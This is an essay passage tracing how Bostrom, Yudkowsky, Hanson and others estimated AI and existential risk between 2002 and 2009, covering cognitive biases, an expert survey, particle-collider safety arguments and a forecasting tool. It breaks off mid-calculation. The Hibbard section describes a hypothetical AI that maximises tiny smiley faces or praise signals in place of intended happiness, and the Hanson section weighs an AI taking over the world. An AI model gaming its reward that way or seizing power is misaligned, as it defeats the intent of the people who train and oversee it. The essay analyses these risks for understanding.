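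He described two ways of estimating the total. The direct way is to list the possible disasters, give each a probability, add these up and subtract the sum from one, which leaves the chance of success. The entries must not overlap for this to work. Ten independent dangers of 10% each add up to 100%, but the chance that at least one of them strikes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or 65%.

Since Bostrom published no figures for the separate disasters, a reader can't repeat the sum.

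The indirect way starts from general facts about humanity's situation. Astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, so some step between an Earth-like planet and a civilisation that visibly colonises space must be extremely improbable, and that step may still lie ahead. Humanity's survival so far is poor evidence of safety, because people would find themselves on a planet that had survived even if most had not. Under Bostrom's simulation argument, people who think they are not living in a simulation must accept either that humanity will almost certainly never reach a posthuman stage, or that almost no posthuman civilisation contains anyone who runs large numbers of simulations of their ancestors. He also suspected that a "good-story bias" makes people find sudden extinction less plausible than an invasion that heroes defeat, because sudden extinction would make a dull film.

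Bostrom acknowledged that some of these reasons were weak. He thought the lack of any sign of extraterrestrial life was little evidence about humanity's chances, because the improbable step may well lie in the past, perhaps in the origin of life. He found the data on people's biases about risk ambiguous. He also wrote that he had no room to explain in detail how the arguments combined. The 25% is therefore his judgement after considering them, not the result of a calculation.

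He thought that even a probability of about 1% would justify serious attention, given how much was at stake. His practical conclusion therefore did not depend on his 25% estimate, but the estimate did show how worried he was.

### What Yudkowsky decided was wrong with his dates

In 2003 Yudkowsky discovered the psychology of judgement, which studies the systematic errors people make when they estimate probabilities. He wrote to the SL4 mailing list on 3 May 2006 that he then "had to throw out all my futurism from previous years and start over".

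Yudkowsky was replying to Bob Seidensticker, who had asked whether they should warn the public about irresponsible predictions, since people believed them. Yudkowsky thought popular futurism could not be fixed, at least not by him. He wrote that building an AI would be easier than getting people "to stop trying to predict AI's arrival time".

Yudkowsky had more respect for the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* was then the best-known work on the subject, but he thought it contained far too many details to be true. Someone creating AI by reverse-engineering the human brain cannot be more likely than someone creating AI by any method. Yudkowsky admitted that this criticism was incomplete, since a physics textbook is also full of details, and that to refute Kurzweil he would have to show that a particular detail was wrong.

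Yudkowsky worked the same ideas into one of his two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. In the August 2006 draft of *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), he recalled once putting a 90% chance on AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, and thinking 2018 the most likely year. By 2006 he regarded this as "complete gibberish" and no longer knew where he had got the numbers.

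The chapter suggests that people who start from a best guess and move outward until the values sound implausible usually stop too soon. Yudkowsky had once widened his range for the Singularity in a similar way, and the psychologists' results suggest that he would have stopped too soon as well.

In one study, subjects gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answers to general-knowledge questions. Of 1,000 answers, 426 fell outside the ranges, when about 20 should have. Another group did better after training, but 19% of the answers still fell outside their ranges. Experts did badly too. Seven geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment would have to be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of being right, and all seven ranges missed. When students named a date by which they were 99% sure of finishing an academic project,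 only 45% finished by then.

This kind of overconfidence counts equally against someone who is sure that AI will destroy humanity and someone who dismisses the danger. Yudkowsky suggested that when an expert calls the odds of a disaster "a million to one" without good data or a well-tested model, the true odds are probably more like twenty to one, though he didn't offer this as an exact conversion. He made an exception for real calculations, such as lottery odds, which are reliable enough to keep ticket sellers in business.

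### Why a vivid story misleads both ways

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than one of its own parts. In the best-known experiment, 88 undergraduates read about Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination, and 89% of them thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first can't be more likely than the second. Professional forecasters made the same mistake in the early 1980s. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension, and gave significantly higher figures.

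Detail can make a frightening scenario seem more likely than it is. Yudkowsky thought people might pay more to prevent a nanotechnological attack by China than to build a defence against such an attack from anyone, although a general defence would protect them in more cases. He similarly criticised reporters who cite the *Terminator* films in stories about AI as if the events in them had already happened.

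Reassuring stories have the same fault. Someone may say that nanotechnology is safe because a United Nations commission will develop it first, stop it from spreading, build a shield against every possible accident and attack, and keep that shield working indefinitely. Each step sounds sensible, but the plan fails if any one of them does. Seven independent steps that are each 90% likely to succeed have only a 48% chance of all succeeding. People tend to overestimate the chance that every step in such a chain will succeed, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. Yudkowsky put human extinction in the second class because any of several disasters could cause it. So people may overestimate the risk of the particular disaster they have just read about and still underestimate the total risk of extinction.

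But the same event can often be described either way, and the psychological research doesn't show which description is fair. Catastrophe from AI looks like a long chain if it requires that someone builds the AI, that it improves quickly, that its goals are bad and that nobody stops it. Survival looks like a long chain if it requires every powerful AI project to get the goals right. A forecaster needs views about AI to choose between these descriptions. Yudkowsky said much the same about takeoff speed, a technical question that "no amount of psychologizing" could answer. He also warned readers against using the research only on their opponents. He wrote that any true idea that makes people uncomfortable will resemble some psychological error.

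He saw a danger in publishing warnings, though he didn't tell people never to publish estimates. If merely suggesting an existential risk were enough to shut down a project, or if no calculation could ever overcome the suspicion, scientists would stop making such suggestions, which he thought would be worse. He added, "I don't know how to solve this problem."

His other chapter was about AI. He began the August 2006 draft by claiming that the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it". An abstract of the published version, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), mentions the lack of data for quantifying the risk and the biases that make the problem worse. The main dispute over the chapter before publication, though, was about how a particular design would fail.

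### Hibbard and the smiley faces

Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, had proposed in a 2001 paper that machines should learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language. This recognition would then be hard-wired into a superintelligence, which would value the happiness it recognised. Yudkowsky used the proposal in his draft as an example of failure. He suggested that a machine that learned happiness from pictures of smiles might end up valuing tiny molecular smiley faces.

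Hibbard thought this absurd, and said so on SL4 and three other mailing lists on 15 June 2006, in a message that also quotes most of Yudkowsky's side. He argued that a machine clever enough to rule the world but unable to tell a smiley face from a person was a contradiction, because a machine that stupid wouldn't be a threat.

Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from classifying them the way a human wants. He told a story about an army neural network that was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks but had learned to detect cloudy days. Nothing in a photograph determines which difference matters. He then gave a more general version. Suppose a machine is trained on three human smiles, marked as good, and a number of dogs, cats, boats and cars, marked as bad. Later it becomes far more powerful and encounters things that were not in its training, including galaxies, nanofactories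 and smiley faces. A rule that counts only human smiles as good and a rule that also counts smiley faces both fit the original examples perfectly. The machine can distinguish a human smile from a smiley face, but however intelligent it is, it can't work out from the examples which rule was intended.

Hibbard answered that people mostly agree about what a human is, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do. By 2004 he had replaced the hard-wired recognition with a system that learned from human agreement what happiness was and then acted to increase it. Yudkowsky thought the change moved the problem without solving it, because such a machine might fill its surroundings with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

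Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky was attacking a poor version of his idea. He had proposed reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, as a general approach and had not chosen an algorithm. He thought it unfair to judge the approach by the failures of simple neural networks. He listed conditions for a fairer test, such as having the machine count dead people as extremely unhappy, so that it would have no reason to kill unhappy people to raise the average. Yudkowsky likened this to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. They settled the practical matter with a footnote and a link to Hibbard's reply.

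Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about classification. An AI could know exactly what humans meant by happiness, and how they would classify a smiley face, and still pursue something else that its training had rewarded. But this showed only that a design like Hibbard's could fail, and Hibbard had never claimed certainty. He thought his newer ideas were "more likely" to produce a friendly AI, and that this was about the best anyone could do, since permanent friendliness could not be proved.

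Neither Yudkowsky nor Hibbard estimated how likely the design was to fail. If Yudkowsky had given it a 95% chance of failing and Hibbard 5%, they could have looked for the step in the argument where they disagreed. If both had said 30%, their disagreement would have been about how much risk was acceptable. Any figures would have been rough, since nobody knew what algorithm a superintelligence would use. But the argument did not include a date that could pass and prove it wrong, and the problem of the smiley faces would be the same for an AI built in 2010 or 2110.

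### "Visibly miscalibrated for years"

People outside the movement were less patient with its forecasts. Dale Carrico, a critic with a doctorate in rhetoric, wrote on his blog against what he called "superlative" talk about technology. Under his post of 3 October 2007, *The Superlative Summary* (Carrico 2007), an anonymous commenter whom another participant called "Utilitarian" tried to summarise Carrico's views fairly. One point was that some transhumanists, such as Goertzel and the AI developer Peter Voss, often made extreme claims about what was practical in the near term and "have been visibly miscalibrated for years". The commenter, who was sympathetic to the movement, agreed with this. The famous phrase is therefore the commenter's wording of Carrico's opinion.

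"Miscalibrated" was a little generous, since it suggests a record of stated probabilities that someone could check, and the thread offers looser claims. Another commenter, jimf, quoted Goertzel's estimate that it would take $5 million to "create Singularity" from his current AI design. Utilitarian had already called such statements ridiculous, and put this one down to self-deception, salesmanship or both, particularly after the failure of Goertzel's earlier company, Webmind. That is a reasonable ground for distrusting Goertzel's next forecast, but it is little evidence about whether an AI would be dangerous if somebody built one.

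The two commenters also argued about whether to state numbers. Jimf had called the movement's projections "extremely, extremely dubious", and Utilitarian asked what that meant numerically. Jimf saw no point in a number "except to provide a false sense of precision and certainty". From memory, he said that Wilson had once accused himself on SL4 of having "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to code an AI. Jimf took this to mean that people on the list thought a lone amateur could produce an AI by accident over a holiday, and the number he gave for that was "a fat zero".

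Utilitarian agreed that the chance was close to zero. He found it more plausible that research on the dangers could make later corporate or military projects more likely to take safety seriously. The request for a number therefore helped separate a claim they both rejected from one they disputed. Utilitarian gave no figures for his own view, but he said that he had estimates, that he used them to decide where to put his effort, and that they were more cautious than those of most transhumanists.

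They also disagreed about acting on small probabilities. Jimf quoted Bertrand Russell's advice that when a mistake would be disastrous, one should act only on what is probably true. Utilitarian objected that this would rule out almost all political action, since the chance that one person's effort changes a policy is usually closer to 0.00001 than to 0.51.

Carrico refused to discuss dates for superintelligence until its advocates could show that they knew what "intelligence" meant. He had no objection to democratic discussion of existential risks, but thought that talk of enormous dangers tended to favour police power and military spending. He still made a rough estimate of probability, judging the chances of advanced AI arising by design and through the evolution of computer viruses to be so close to zero that comparing them was a waste of time.

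Utilitarian did not want to rely on these private impressions, and offered to help pay for a professional survey of AI researchers' opinions, like the ones conducted on global warming for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. He also noticed that Yudkowsky was by then "careful to avoid making predictions or claims about probability of success", and attributed this to the research on overconfidence. This caution protected Yudkowsky from the charge against Goertzel and Voss. But even readers who accepted everything he had written about smiley faces could not tell whether he thought the chance of disaster was 10% or 90%.

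## 2008: the objection to invented probabilities

In October 2007 the commenter Utilitarian offered to help pay for a professional survey of AI researchers. Nine months later Sandberg and Bostrom ran an informal survey of people attending a conference on catastrophes. At the same conference a speaker multiplied two guesses to estimate the risk that a particle collider would destroy the world. Yudkowsky was there, and later that month he wrote a blog post advising people not to make up probabilities like these in most cases.

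### The survey at the Oxford conference

The Future of Humanity Institute held the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference from 17 to 20 July 2008 and, on the first evening, launched *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the book with Yudkowsky's two chapters. The conference programme (2008) lists talks on comets, influenza, insurance and nuclear terrorism, two talks by Yudkowsky and one by Hanson. In the conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), James Hughes promised to describe the over-optimism, over-pessimism, fatalism and messianism he found in both religious prophecies and modern talk about technology.

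Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. For most of the dangers, participants gave one figure for at least a million deaths, one for at least a billion and one for human extinction. These are some of the median answers:

| Danger | 1 million dead | 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
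| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotechnological weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| All causes together | – | – | 19% |

The 5% estimate for extinction by AI is unconditional and has a date. For AI, the medians for a billion deaths and for extinction are the same, while for nuclear war the median for extinction is a tenth of the median for a billion deaths. Many respondents apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone, but that some people would survive a nuclear war.

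Unlike Bostrom's 25% of 2002, the survey's total of 19% can be checked against estimates for individual dangers. If we leave out nuclear wars, which the figure for all wars already includes, and treat the other listed dangers as independent, the medians combine to about 16%. That leaves roughly three percentage points for everything not on the list, so 19% is a reasonable total given the individual estimates, though those could still be bad guesses.

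Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, although some people may have left a question blank because they thought the chance was zero. If a third of the participants did this on a question, the true median would be the 25th percentile of the recorded answers. Sandberg and Bostrom also expected bias from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind, and from the tendency to give a higher total when a question lists the possible causes separately. They did not state how many people answered, though they plotted each answer as a dot.

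The choice of respondents is also a problem. People who think catastrophes are unlikely have less reason to spend four days at a conference about them, and some participants may have filled in the form after hearing Yudkowsky speak about AI. The 5% figure is a fair summary of this audience's guesses but weak evidence about the risk.

### One in a thousand, twice

The Large Hadron Collider, at the CERN laboratory in Geneva, was about to start colliding protons at higher energies than any earlier machine. Some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others worried about strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself, or about a collapse of the vacuum that would spread at the speed of light. Physicists usually answered that cosmic rays constantly cause collisions at least as violent, and that these have not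 destroyed the Moon or the stars.

One of those physicists, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke on the second day. He had recently written a safety analysis with Steven Giddings that found "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes. According to the 2017 paper *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Mangano spoke in Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

Yudkowsky described a talk that took a different view. He said the speaker put the chance of a mistake in the safety paper's theory, model or arithmetic at 1 in 1,000 or more. If there was a mistake, the chance that the collider would destroy the world was also at least 1 in 1,000. Multiplying these gives a chance of at least one in a million. With 6.5 billion people alive, that is equivalent to 6,500 certain deaths, not counting future generations. The speaker concluded that CERN should not switch the machine on.

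Yudkowsky didn't name the speaker, but it was almost certainly Rafaela Hillerbrand, Toby Ord or Sandberg. They presented a paper that used the collider as its test case on the last day, about an hour after Yudkowsky's talk on AI.

### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the method in full that October. They asked the reader to imagine a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report can only give the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then by the ordinary rules of probability

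P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A),

where the upright bar means "given". The report supplies P(X|A), and the reader has to estimate the rest. In their example there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of the catastrophe if it is. This gives

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

which is about a thousand times the report's own figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the report had given Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ instead of one in a billion, the answer would fall by only a tenth of one per cent.

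Yudkowsky heard these two figures applied to the collider, but the published paper applies them to an imaginary report. For the collider, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable loss, using numbers they stressed were only illustrations. If society will accept 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of disaster, P(X), must be below 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of a serious error in the safety argument is as low as 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given such an error must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument, and they wanted further analysis before anyone relied on the safety report.

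They did have some evidence about how often arguments are flawed. One study had estimated that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong.

An argument can also fail in its theory, its model or its calculations, so they split P(A) into three factors. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because his theory left out heating by radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 understood the physics, but their model omitted a reaction that supplied most of the energy, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one program used imperial units where another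 expected metric.

An earlier collider, at Brookhaven in the United States, was a closer comparison. A key part of its safety case used an argument of around thirty steps to put the risk from strange matter below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the limit the argument was meant to establish. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a serious flaw in the safety case, which had overlooked the problem Bostrom raised in 2002, that survival so far is poor evidence of safety. They corrected for this and still found a risk below 10⁻¹² a year, which supported the experts' conclusion that the collider was safe.

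This matters for the other unknown, P(X|not A), the probability that the world ends if the safety argument is flawed. Physicists can count retractions, but nobody has a comparable record for estimating this probability. Ord and colleagues admitted that "we really have very little idea" what value to give it.

They also considered the objection that the method proves too much, since nobody can rule out every way in which dropping a pencil might end the world. They replied that without a plausible mechanism, refusing to drop the pencil is equally likely to end it, so the two risks cancel. Their own paper might also be mistaken, but even if there were a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value, the imaginary report's estimate of one in a billion would still rise to about one in ten million.

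For an extremely small estimate, almost any allowance for error raises the risk. For an extremely high one, the same allowance lowers it. Someone whose argument makes catastrophe from AI 90% likely, but who gives the argument itself only a 60% chance of being sound, and thinks the risk would otherwise be 10%, should say

(0.9 × 0.6) + (0.1 × 0.4) = 0.58, or 58%.

These numbers are invented, but arguments about a technology nobody has built are surely more likely to be flawed than a thirty-step calculation in physics. So the doubtful second term could make up much of the answer for AI.

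### "Numbers should come from numbers"

In his post *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, Yudkowsky objected to the two figures, which he thought gave an "air of authority" to guesses. He did not dispute the formula, and wrote that he would have accepted the reasoning if the speaker had put it in words: the papers or the theory might be wrong, and in that case there was still some chance of disaster.

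He began by distinguishing the laws of probability from the practice of reasoning with stated probabilities. The laws hold even when nobody can do the calculation, which is often the case. Evolution has given people other ways of handling uncertainty. Someone trying to catch a ball should rely on these abilities, which already work well, rather than work out a probability for each spot where the ball might land and then calculate which muscle movements have the highest expected value.

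Yudkowsky conceded that the laws of probability still apply to a baseball player catching a ball. Someone could offer her a choice between $10,000 if the ball lands in a certain square and $10,000 if a die comes up six. If her answers to such offers don't fit any consistent set of probabilities, she will accept some combination of bets that is sure to lose money, which philosophers call a Dutch book. Yudkowsky replied that she has more reason to catch the ball than to be consistent. A consistent set of beliefs can also be entirely wrong.

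This led him to the rule "Numbers should come from numbers." Someone with only a feeling of doubt should not turn it into "one in a thousand", because the events she describes that way won't happen once in a thousand times. He allowed that putting a number on a feeling may expose a conjunction fallacy or a contradiction, and he thought that any real numerical basis was probably better than a vague feeling.

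He thought the two collider figures did harm in other ways as well. Quoting them obscured the consequences of applying the same reasoning to other experiments. It also implied that one more physics paper might change the decision, which he found disingenuous, because no paper could remove the worry that the analysis was wrong. He wanted people to debate the general rule of banning experiments whenever nobody can be absolutely certain that they are safe, since they would then think of more past cases and more of the rule's drawbacks. He suspected that the speakers would have made up the same numbers whatever physicists had published, and gave this a "probability of 75%", presumably as a joke, since he hadn't calculated that figure either.

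The rule counts most against the figure for the chance of disaster given an error, because no statistics support it. The error rate of one in a thousand does have statistical support, though mostly from medicine. A product is no more reliable than its least reliable factor, so Yudkowsky was right to distrust the one in a million, but the same objection doesn't refute the claim that at least one safety paper in a thousand is wrong.

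He was less convincing about new papers. As Ord and colleagues pointed out in October, a second argument that is independent of the first reduces the chance that both fail. If each fails once in a thousand times, both fail once in a million times, and with the same guess for the last factor the expected deaths fall from about 6,500 to about 6 or 7. Giddings and Mangano had built their case in this way:

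- Black holes should evaporate at once.
- If they did not, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge. Those made by cosmic rays would then be as dangerous as the collider's, and they have done no harm.
- If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to eat the Earth than the planet has left, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

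But even after describing these three layers, Ord and colleagues granted an error rate of 1 in 10,000 only "for the sake of argument". That gives some support to Yudkowsky's suspicion that no paper would have satisfied them.

His general rule is also awkward for his own organisation, the Singularity Institute, whose 2004 policy of proof before building is close to the rule he seems to have expected people to reject for physics. He could answer that a badly designed AI has a plausible way of killing people and the collider hardly has one. This may well be true, but it is a claim that one risk is more probable than the other.

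### The inconsistency he left open

Near the end of the post, Yudkowsky described a contradiction in his own attitudes. A lottery machine with a well-defined one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him much more than the Large Hadron Collider did, so he seemed to think the collider's risk was below one in a million. But he did not believe he could make a million statements with as much authority as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once, which implied that the risk was above one in a million.

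As a second example, he said he would worry more about a lottery machine with a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world than about a machine that would destroy it if the God of the Bible existed. Yet he didn't think he could make a billion independent statements as secure as "There is no God" and be wrong only about once.

Yudkowsky wrote that he was not sure what to do about this. If two maps of the same place disagree, changing one to match the other doesn't make either more accurate, so he preferred to wait until he could see which belief was wrong. This is honest, but if he acted on both inconsistent attitudes, he could end up paying to replace the one-in-a-million lottery with the collider, and then paying again to change back.

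### What words leave out

Yudkowsky said this was why he generally wrote "maybe", "probably" and "surely" instead of "40%", "70%" and "95%". But people also act on estimates given in words. CERN had to switch the collider on or leave it off. Anyone who accepted a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and voted to switch it on was acting as if the risk were below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, whatever words they used. Two members of a committee could both call a disaster "very unlikely" without knowing that one meant 1 in 100 and the other one in a million. By the same arithmetic, the first would be accepting 65 million expected deaths and the second 6,500.

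Words are also hard to score. If a forecaster says "probably" about ten events and six happen, nobody can tell whether she judged well, but if she said 90% each time, she was overconfident. In the research that had turned Yudkowsky against his early forecasts, psychologists could detect overconfidence only because their subjects had stated percentages.

The comparison with catching a ball is also weakest for the catastrophes he applied it to. A fielder can trust her instincts because she has made thousands of catches and learned within seconds whether each one worked. Nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting the end of the world. An untrained feeling about a collider or a superintelligence is therefore no more likely to be accurate than a number made up to express it, and the number at least lets other people see what the feeling implies.

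The main danger is that people will forget where the number came from, because "one in a million" looks the same on the page whether it comes from a lottery or from two guesses. A sensible compromise is to state the guess, say that it is a guess, and revise it as soon as it fits badly with one's other beliefs. The Singularity Institute soon asked the public for such guesses itself, in a forecasting model called The Uncertain Future.

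### Hanson's outside view

In November and December 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it took over the world. Their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky recalled meeting Hanson at a recent conference in Oxford, presumably the one in July. Hanson had suggested checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth rates. The suggestion surprised Yudkowsky, because it "had never occurred to" him that his theory should produce quantitative predictions.

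Hanson preferred the outside view, or forecasting from similar past cases. He counted perhaps four times when growth had suddenly become much faster, with the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Extending this pattern, he expected another jump within about a century, after which the economy would double every week to month.

Yudkowsky thought this worked only for some problems. An engineer can calculate the path of a moon rocket before anyone has launched one, because every part is predictable. For a project that resembles many earlier projects, the outside view is better, because people who plan in detail tend to forget what can go wrong. For something new, he recommended what he called the weak inside view, which meant thinking through the causes and drawing only loose conclusions, and only where the evidence strongly favored one side. For example, he thought technology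 ought to advance faster if engineers' minds ran a million times faster, but he would not say how much faster.

Hanson calculated his estimates from data, but he first had to decide which past events to count, and there is no formula for that. Yudkowsky thought the only good comparison for a self-improving AI was the origin of life. He complained that to put brains, farming, industry and AI under the word "singularity" was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". Hanson answered that thousands of economists had tested these ideas about growth over decades. Yudkowsky replied that they had tested them on human beings, and he was talking about minds that were not human. Four cases that Hanson had chosen himself could hardly settle the argument.

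Hanson did give probabilities. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series of jumps failed to continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between 1/4 and 1/2. He said their largest disagreement was about whether a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson gave this less than 1%, and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%". The second figure is only a lower bound, and it is Hanson's reading of Yudkowsky's view. In the comments reprinted with the post, Yudkowsky corrected Hanson about who had invented the idea of an intelligence explosion but did not dispute the 10%. Neither figure is an estimate of the risk of extinction, since an AI might take over and treat people well.

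Yudkowsky used many numbers himself, but they measured speeds and sizes. He estimated that a group of 2-gigahertz processors could perform about 10¹⁵ operations one after another in a week, and about 10¹⁹ in a century. A week and a century are close together on a scale that runs from the shortest physical time to the age of the universe. He therefore argued that an AI that took off at all would probably do so in less than a week or more than a century.

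Yudkowsky called this a "pretty naive version" of the argument, and it is. The conclusion comes from counting in powers of ten. Someone counting in years would find a great deal of room between a week and a century. In the same post he made fun of a man who put his chance of winning a lottery at fifty-fifty because he would either win or not. In both cases, the answer depends on how the possibilities are divided.

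To judge his own confidence, Yudkowsky asked himself what he knew and how he knew it, whether he worried about one day having to write an excuse, and how indignant he would be if his argument proved wrong. He wrote that he would be "downright indignant" if superintelligences made slower progress than human engineers. These tests follow the advice in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* because they use a feeling without converting it into a number. They may have helped him, but Hanson couldn't compare Yudkowsky's indignation with his own.

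Hanson's rough figures could be checked against each other. If there is at least a 1/4 chance that the series of jumps breaks down, and less than a 1% chance of a sudden takeover by a single AI, then

P(takeover, given that the series breaks down) < 0.01 ÷ 0.25 = 0.04, or 4%.

Using 1/2 instead of 1/4 lowers the limit to 2%. So Hanson was committed to thinking that Yudkowsky's scenario would be very unlikely even if his own historical pattern failed. His main reason was that he expected AI developers to share so many components and standards that no single project could get far ahead. But a limit of 4% is a strong claim to make if his main forecasting method had failed, and an opponent could have challenged him on it. Nobody could check Yudkowsky's view in the same way, because he gave no probability for the takeover. When people asked for his estimates some years later, he would offer only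 minimum figures.

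## 2008 to 2010: the Singularity Institute's own forecasting models

In July 2008, Yudkowsky advised people not to turn feelings into percentages. That same month, a programmer on a Singularity Institute project was looking for software to help people do this. In *Interactive, Web-based scenario modeling?* (Bishop, 2008), he asked an online group whether any website let people draw their estimates on a graph, see what the estimates implied, and share the result as "the world according to me". Nobody answered, but his colleagues were already writing their own program, which became The Uncertain Future. In October 2009, Anna Salamon, who had worked on it, gave a talk in which she put the risk from AI at 7% and calculated how many lives a dollar could save.

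### The questions and the curves

Seven people did most of the work on the Singularity Institute's forecasting tool, *Uncertain Future*, in the summer of 2008, according to the notes that accompany its code. They included Michael Anissimov, who later publicly defended using such numerical estimates. Five of the seven presented the tool at a conference in Spain in July 2009, and the Institute announced its release that December.

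In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (2009), Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues complained that the best-known futurists each described a single future. Kurzweil, for instance, gave ranges of dates for AI without saying how likely they were. The paper argued that people tend to trust a story they can picture, so policymakers neglect futures that nobody has described. The institute's forecasting tool was meant to make users spread their belief over many futures.

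It had one main question, "When will human-level AI be invented?", which The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"* divides into four parts:

- Is human-level AI possible in principle?
- How long will it take if nothing unusual happens?
- What if a nuclear war or another catastrophe interrupts the research?
- What if some way of boosting human brains speeds it up?

Human-level AI meant a machine that could solve problems, take initiative and achieve goals about as well as a person. It did not have to be conscious or have a sense of humour. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* distinguish two ways of building one. Programmers might copy the brain in software without fully understanding it, or design an AI from a theory of intelligence. Copying the brain might need only the hardware of the time, or it might need a computer a billion times faster than the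 fastest then in existence. Users had to estimate how much computing power was necessary and how long Moore's law would last.

For most questions, the user adjusted a curve with a single hump, centred on their best guess and wider if they were less sure. Most of the curves were log-normal, which means they expressed uncertainty as a factor. For example, if someone's best guess for the brain's computing power were 10¹⁶ operations per second, give or take a factor of 100 (these numbers are invented), a log-normal curve would put about two-thirds of the probability between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁸. An ordinary bell curve would be a poor choice here, because one wide enough to reach 10¹⁸ would also give a good deal of probability to negative computing power.

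For dates, the developers applied the user's uncertainty factor to the number of years since 1950. A best guess of 2030 is 80 years, so a factor of 1.25 puts the middle two-thirds of the curve between 64 and 100 years, or from 2014 to 2050. The curve therefore extends further on the late side than on the early side. Some users wanted to draw curves of any shape, but the developers refused because "the world doesn't fit into a web app".

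The tool listed published opinions beside each question because nobody is an expert on all of them. Rayhawk and colleagues imagined a user called Bob who knows about AI but not about nuclear war. Bob could accept the experts' view of the nuclear risk and enter his own view of AI. If he and another user, Jane, disagreed about when AI would arrive, they could compare their answers to see whether the disagreement came from their views on hardware, software or war.

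The listed opinions varied widely in quality. For disasters other than nuclear war, users could read that the astronomer Martin Rees gave human extinction this century a 50% chance, and that people had often predicted the end of the world and always been wrong. But the question was about a disaster that delays AI by decades, which is not the same event as extinction. A button beside some of the opinions loaded the developers' interpretation of it as a curve. The tool also contained an arithmetic error. It reported an estimate, based on an argument by the philosopher John Leslie, of a 0.4% to 0.8% chance of catastrophe by 2070, and converted this to 0.67% to 1.3% per decade. Over six decades, the correct figure is about a tenth of that. A user who deferred to the experts on this question might have entered a risk ten times too high.

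### How the answers combine

A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows why the developers asked for separate answers. Suppose a user expects AI by 2050 because computers will be fast enough, programmers will then find the right software, and no disaster will intervene. She gives enough hardware a chance of 0.7, the software a chance of 0.5 given the hardware, and no disruption a chance of 0.8 given both. Her expected story has a probability of

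0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.28, or 28%.

She gives each of the three steps at least a 50% chance, but the whole story she expects has only a 28% chance, which makes it less likely than two of the three alternatives. There is a 30% chance that the hardware falls short, a 35% chance that the hardware arrives without the software, and a 7% chance that a disaster stops a project that had both.

Rayhawk and colleagues reported that "for many users" the sequence of events they expected had only a minority of their total probability, but did not say how many people had tried the tool. The 28% may also be lower than the user's probability of AI by 2050, because she has to add any chance that AI arrives by another route that needs less hardware.

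The actual tool also had to account for timing, so the developers used a continuous-time Bayesian network. This is a model of linked variables in which any variable can change at any moment, at a rate that depends on the current state of the variables linked to it. For example, a catastrophe might slow researchers' progress toward AI, and better brains might speed it up. The developers fixed the links, and the numbers came from the user's curves. A run ended when AI arrived, when a catastrophe struck, or in 2070.

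Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI arrives at a steady rate of 2% a year and catastrophe at 0.5% a year. Over sixty years, the chance that neither happens is

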